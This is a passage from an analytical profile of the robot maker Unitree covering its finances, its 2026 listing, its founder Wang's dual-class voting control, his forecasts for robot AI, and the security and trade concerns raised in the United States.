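AI may have been the reason for the change of plan, but the research budget did not reflect it at first. Robot engineers often call the software that controls movement the "cerebellum" and the software that understands requests and plans tasks the "brain". Unitree spent its early research money mainly on the body and the cerebellum, and only began to spend more on the brain in 2024, after H1 was on sale. It could wait because many customers were laboratories that wanted to write the software themselves, as they had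 with the robot dogs. The body and cerebellum were enough for H1 to perform a standing backflip in early 2024 and, according to the company, to reach 10 metres a second in 2026.

### Revenue and profit

In January 2025, 16 H1 robots danced on the Spring Festival Gala, the most-watched programme on Chinese state television. Unitree says its growth that year was closely linked to the surge of interest in robots that began at about the same time. All amounts in the table are in millions of yuan.

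| Year | Revenue | Of which humanoids | Adjusted net profit | Reported net profit | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 | 3 | −18 | −11 | 50 |
| 2024 | 393 | 107 | 78 | 95 | 70 |
| 2025 | 1,699 | 868 | 591 | 278 | 145 |

Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, over a quarter of the world market by Campbell's account. Humanoid revenue divided by that number comes to at most about 158,000 yuan, or some 22,000 dollars, per robot. Revenue from robot dogs tripled to 698 million yuan. Despite Wang's reputation for low prices, the company kept about 60% of its sales revenue after the direct cost of making its products, up from 44% in 2023. It had evidently become much better than its competitors at making robots cheaply, or at least had few rivals who could force it to pass on the savings.

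Reported profit in 2025 was less than half of adjusted profit because of shares for staff. In June the company's staff shareholding vehicle, Shanghai Yuyi, bought new shares on favourable terms. Accounting rules treat the benefit as pay, so Unitree recorded an expense of 349 million yuan although no cash left the company. Other one-off items added back about 37 million:

591 − 349 + 37 ≈ 278 million yuan

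The adjusted figure is the better guide to how well the robots sold, but it overstates the return to shareholders because it excludes the charge for staff shares, which are a real cost to them. Unitree took a similar, smaller charge in 2022. Wang has also promised to pass his own interest in the vehicle to employees after the listing, which will bring further charges.

Growth slowed in 2026 and profit fell. The first-quarter figures below come from the prospectus, and the third-quarter figures come from Unitree's first report as a listed company. The second-quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus those two quarters.

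| 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Adjusted net profit (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 423 | +68% | 40 | −53% |
| Second quarter | about 729 | +39% | about 204 | −6% |
| Third quarter | 665 | +70% | 105 | −17% |

The company blamed the poor first quarter on the cost of research and of promoting itself through the 2026 gala. By the third quarter, research took 19 per cent of revenue. Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) attributes the increase in research spending mainly to AI models, computing power and new staff. Adjusted net profit for the nine months fell 19 per cent, while reported net profit rose 271 per cent only because the large charge for staff shares had depressed the 2025 figure.

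Competition may be a more lasting problem than research spending. Yicai Global also cites two market research firms that rank AgiBot, a Chinese rival, ahead of Unitree in humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026.

### The listing of August 2026

Unitree sold 40,446,434 new shares, a tenth of its total after the sale, at 150.80 yuan each. The official announcement in 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, gives the proceeds as 6.1 billion yuan before costs and the company's value at that price as 61 billion. The earlier figure of 42 billion yuan matches the original plan to raise 4.2 billion by selling a tenth of the company. Investors had valued the company at 12.7 billion yuan in June 2025.

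Even the issue price was 103 times adjusted earnings per share for 2025, or 219 times reported earnings, compared with an average of about 39 times for Chinese makers of general machinery.

The shares began trading on Shanghai's STAR Market on 19 August and opened at 1,100 yuan, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, reports that they rose 460 per cent on the first day, which implies a close of about 844 yuan, and fell 19 per cent on the second. He adds that large first-day jumps are common in China because regulators tend to hold issue prices down. The shares fell to 404 yuan on 15 October and had recovered to 666 by 29 October, and such large swings within ten weeks make the price poor evidence of what the company is worth.

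Unitree planned to spend 2.02 billion yuan of the proceeds on AI models for robots, about 14 times its research spending in 2025. Another 1.11 billion was for robot bodies, 445 million for new products and 624 million for a factory. 中国证券报 reported that DeepSeek, the Hangzhou AI developer, bought shares in the offering and agreed to hold them for 36 months. According to the announcement, Unitree favoured AI developers when choosing strategic investors because they could help its robots understand complicated settings.

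### Ten votes a share

After the offering Wang directly owned 86,714,964 shares, or 21.4 per cent of the company. Of these, 44,074,296 are Class A shares, which carry ten votes each on most matters. Every other share carries one. The company therefore has

404,464,340 + 9 × 44,074,296 = 801,133,004 votes

and Wang's own shares carry

10 × 44,074,296 + 42,640,668 = 483,383,628 votes

which is 60.3 per cent. He also controls the staff vehicle.

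| Holder | Shares (millions) | Share of company | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, directly | 86.7 | 21.4% | 60.3% |
| Staff vehicle, controlled by Wang | 39.8 | 9.8% | 5.0% |
| Everyone else | 277.9 | 68.7% | 34.7% |

The combined 65.3 per cent matches the ceiling in the prospectus. 郑 (2026) reported the same ceiling in *宇树科技8月7日网上路演 定价与估值受关注* just before the offering. Shareholders approved the arrangement in May 2025, before the company applied to list.

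The STAR Market's rules make every share carry one vote on five matters:

- changing the company's articles of association
- changing the number of votes that a Class A share carries
- appointing or dismissing independent directors
- appointing or dismissing the auditor
- merging, dividing or dissolving the company, or changing its legal form

These protections are weaker than they look, because Wang and the vehicle still hold 31.3 per cent of the votes when each share carries one vote. Changing the articles takes two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, so he can block a change whenever holders of less than about 94 per cent of the shares take part. Most other questions need only half the votes, which he already has. Outside shareholders have no realistic way to remove him, although under the exchange's rules his Class A shares become ordinary ones if he sells them or leaves.

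Wang has the votes to approve the company's work, and he also runs it as general manager (CEO in the English-language press) and chief technology officer. Some products seem to start with him. He told Campbell that after watching a mixed martial arts fight he went to his laboratory with the idea of a bigger boxing robot, then wondered about one that could carry a person. The result was GD01, a half-tonne machine with a cockpit in its chest. A professional manager might have had trouble getting a board to approve it.

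Wang also heads a robot research institute linked to Shanghai University, where he built XDog, and sits on the national committee for humanoid robot standards. In February 2025 he was in the front row at President Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs, alongside the founder of Huawei and the chairman of the carmaker BYD.

### AGI and the "ChatGPT moment"

Wang's letter to investors at the front of the prospectus ends by inviting them to help achieve AGI, which he calls humanity's "ultimate dream". The prospectus defines AGI as AI that has general cognitive abilities comparable to a person's and can learn and plan in unfamiliar settings. According to the risk section, however, Unitree had not yet put its own general-purpose AI model into its robots on a large scale, nor had it collected real-world training data on a large scale.

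His nearer goal is a "ChatGPT moment" for robots. He explained it to Campbell as the point at which a robot can carry out 80 per cent of spoken commands in a setting that is 80 per cent unfamiliar. This is a demanding test. If a household chore has ten steps and the robot must get each one right, it needs a success rate p per step such that

p¹⁰ = 0.8, so p ≈ 0.978

A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps would finish only 60 per cent of such chores. But even a robot that passed the test would fail one command in five. That is tolerable for folding laundry but not for looking after a sick person, which Wang also expects home robots to do within ten years.

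His forecasts of when this will happen have moved about a good deal.

| Date | Forecast | Latest year implied | What he was forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Within five years at the latest | 2030 | The breakthrough moment for robots |
| July 2026 | Two to ten years | 2036 | 80% of commands in an 80% unfamiliar setting |
| 20 August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five or even ten at the slowest | 2036 | About 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place |
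| Mid-October 2026 | One to two years | 2028 | A "turning point" |
| 22 October 2026 | One to two or two to three years | 2029 | A breakthrough in physical AI |

The July and August 2026 forecasts concern the same test. The October ones use the same slogan without the 80 per cent figure, so he may have had an easier milestone in mind. In mid-October he also treated large-scale use separately, saying that robots still had to become more adaptable and efficient, which would very likely take "the next few years". The apparent jump from ten years to two probably reflects both optimism and a looser definition.

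Wang gave OpenAI's recently released GPT-6 as a reason for his optimism. He said Unitree was trying it on all kinds of robots with very good results, and he thought its successor, GPT-7, might remove the remaining obstacles completely.

This is hard to reconcile with his own account of those obstacles. At Unitree's partner conference on 22 October he said AI models had largely solved planning and navigation, but robots still lacked precision and reliability when handling objects. Their sensors are inexact, and their limbs do not move precisely as commanded. In August he had described movements going wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". A better language model helps most with planning, which he considers largely solved, and does not make finger sensors more accurate.

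A better model could help indirectly by writing better control software, and Wang is betting on this. China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026) describes the system he wants, in which an AI model searches research papers, writes control code, tests it in simulation and then runs it on a real robot. AI systems and engineers score the result, and the model uses the scores in its next attempt. If this works, robots could learn to compensate for errors that their hardware cannot avoid. But real robots move slowly, and someone has to reset them when they fail. Wang conceded on 5 November that automated self-improvement was progressing more slowly in robotics than in large AI models, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026).

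Unitree is also developing two kinds of control system for its robots. A vision-language-action model learns to turn camera images and a spoken instruction directly into movements. A world-model-action system learns to predict how the surroundings will respond, then uses those predictions to choose what to do. Wang prefers the second. He said in August 2025 that the first kind could not get enough good data about the physical world, and recalls that people attacked him for saying so. The industry has since moved towards world models, which is a point in his favour. In November he said that Unitree had used a world model to make two robots fight each other without human control, choosing from a dozen to 20 moves. That is an advance in autonomy, but fighting does not require much precision, because a punch can land even if it is several centimetres off target.

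Analysts at JPMorgan say Unitree still has to prove that it can create value in intelligence as well as hardware. Wang's record supports their caution. He has repeatedly delivered better and cheaper robot bodies, but in August 2026 he admitted that Unitree's robots worked less efficiently than people and needed retraining for every new task.

### "Controllable boundaries"

Wang told Campbell that society will adopt robots step by step. He said that if robots perform badly or are unpopular in one sector, companies can move them to another, so "everything remains well within controllable boundaries".

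This is a reasonable description of how a cautious manufacturer would behave, and so far Unitree has held back from large-scale deployment. But it is a weak answer to the worry about jobs that Campbell raises. Employers gain from replacing workers with robots, and the workers who dislike the change have no say in whether the robots go elsewhere. The answer also depends on change being slow, while the self-improving system Wang is building is meant to make it fast.

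Gradual adoption does not prevent hacking either. Campbell points out that a hijacked robot can do harm that a language model can only suggest. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several of Unitree's robot dogs and humanoids. It let a nearby attacker take full control of one robot and use it to hack the next. A company can fix such a flaw, but each new flaw is more serious because of the number of robots already in use.

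In the United States the main objections concern national security and subsidies. On 3 June 2026 three members of Congress, from both parties, introduced the Guard Act, which would ban Chinese robots that the government considers a security threat. One of them, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, accused Unitree of relying on "generous state subsidies" and threatening to bankrupt American competitors.

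A foreign-made machine with cameras, microphones and an internet connection is a security risk if its maker's government can put pressure on the maker, whether or not Wang intends any harm. The subsidy charge is harder to support from the accounts. Unitree recorded 5.6 million yuan of one-off government grants in the first quarter of 2026, about 1.3 per cent of revenue. That figure excludes grants tied to its normal business and other help such as investment by state-backed funds, several of which own shares. Still, Unitree keeps 60 per cent of its sales revenue after production costs, so it is not obviously selling below cost.

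Unitree warns in its prospectus that tighter American restrictions could reduce its foreign sales and interrupt its supply of imported materials. Customers outside China provided 44 per cent of its main revenue in 2025, and it buys about a fifth of its materials from abroad through Chinese agents.
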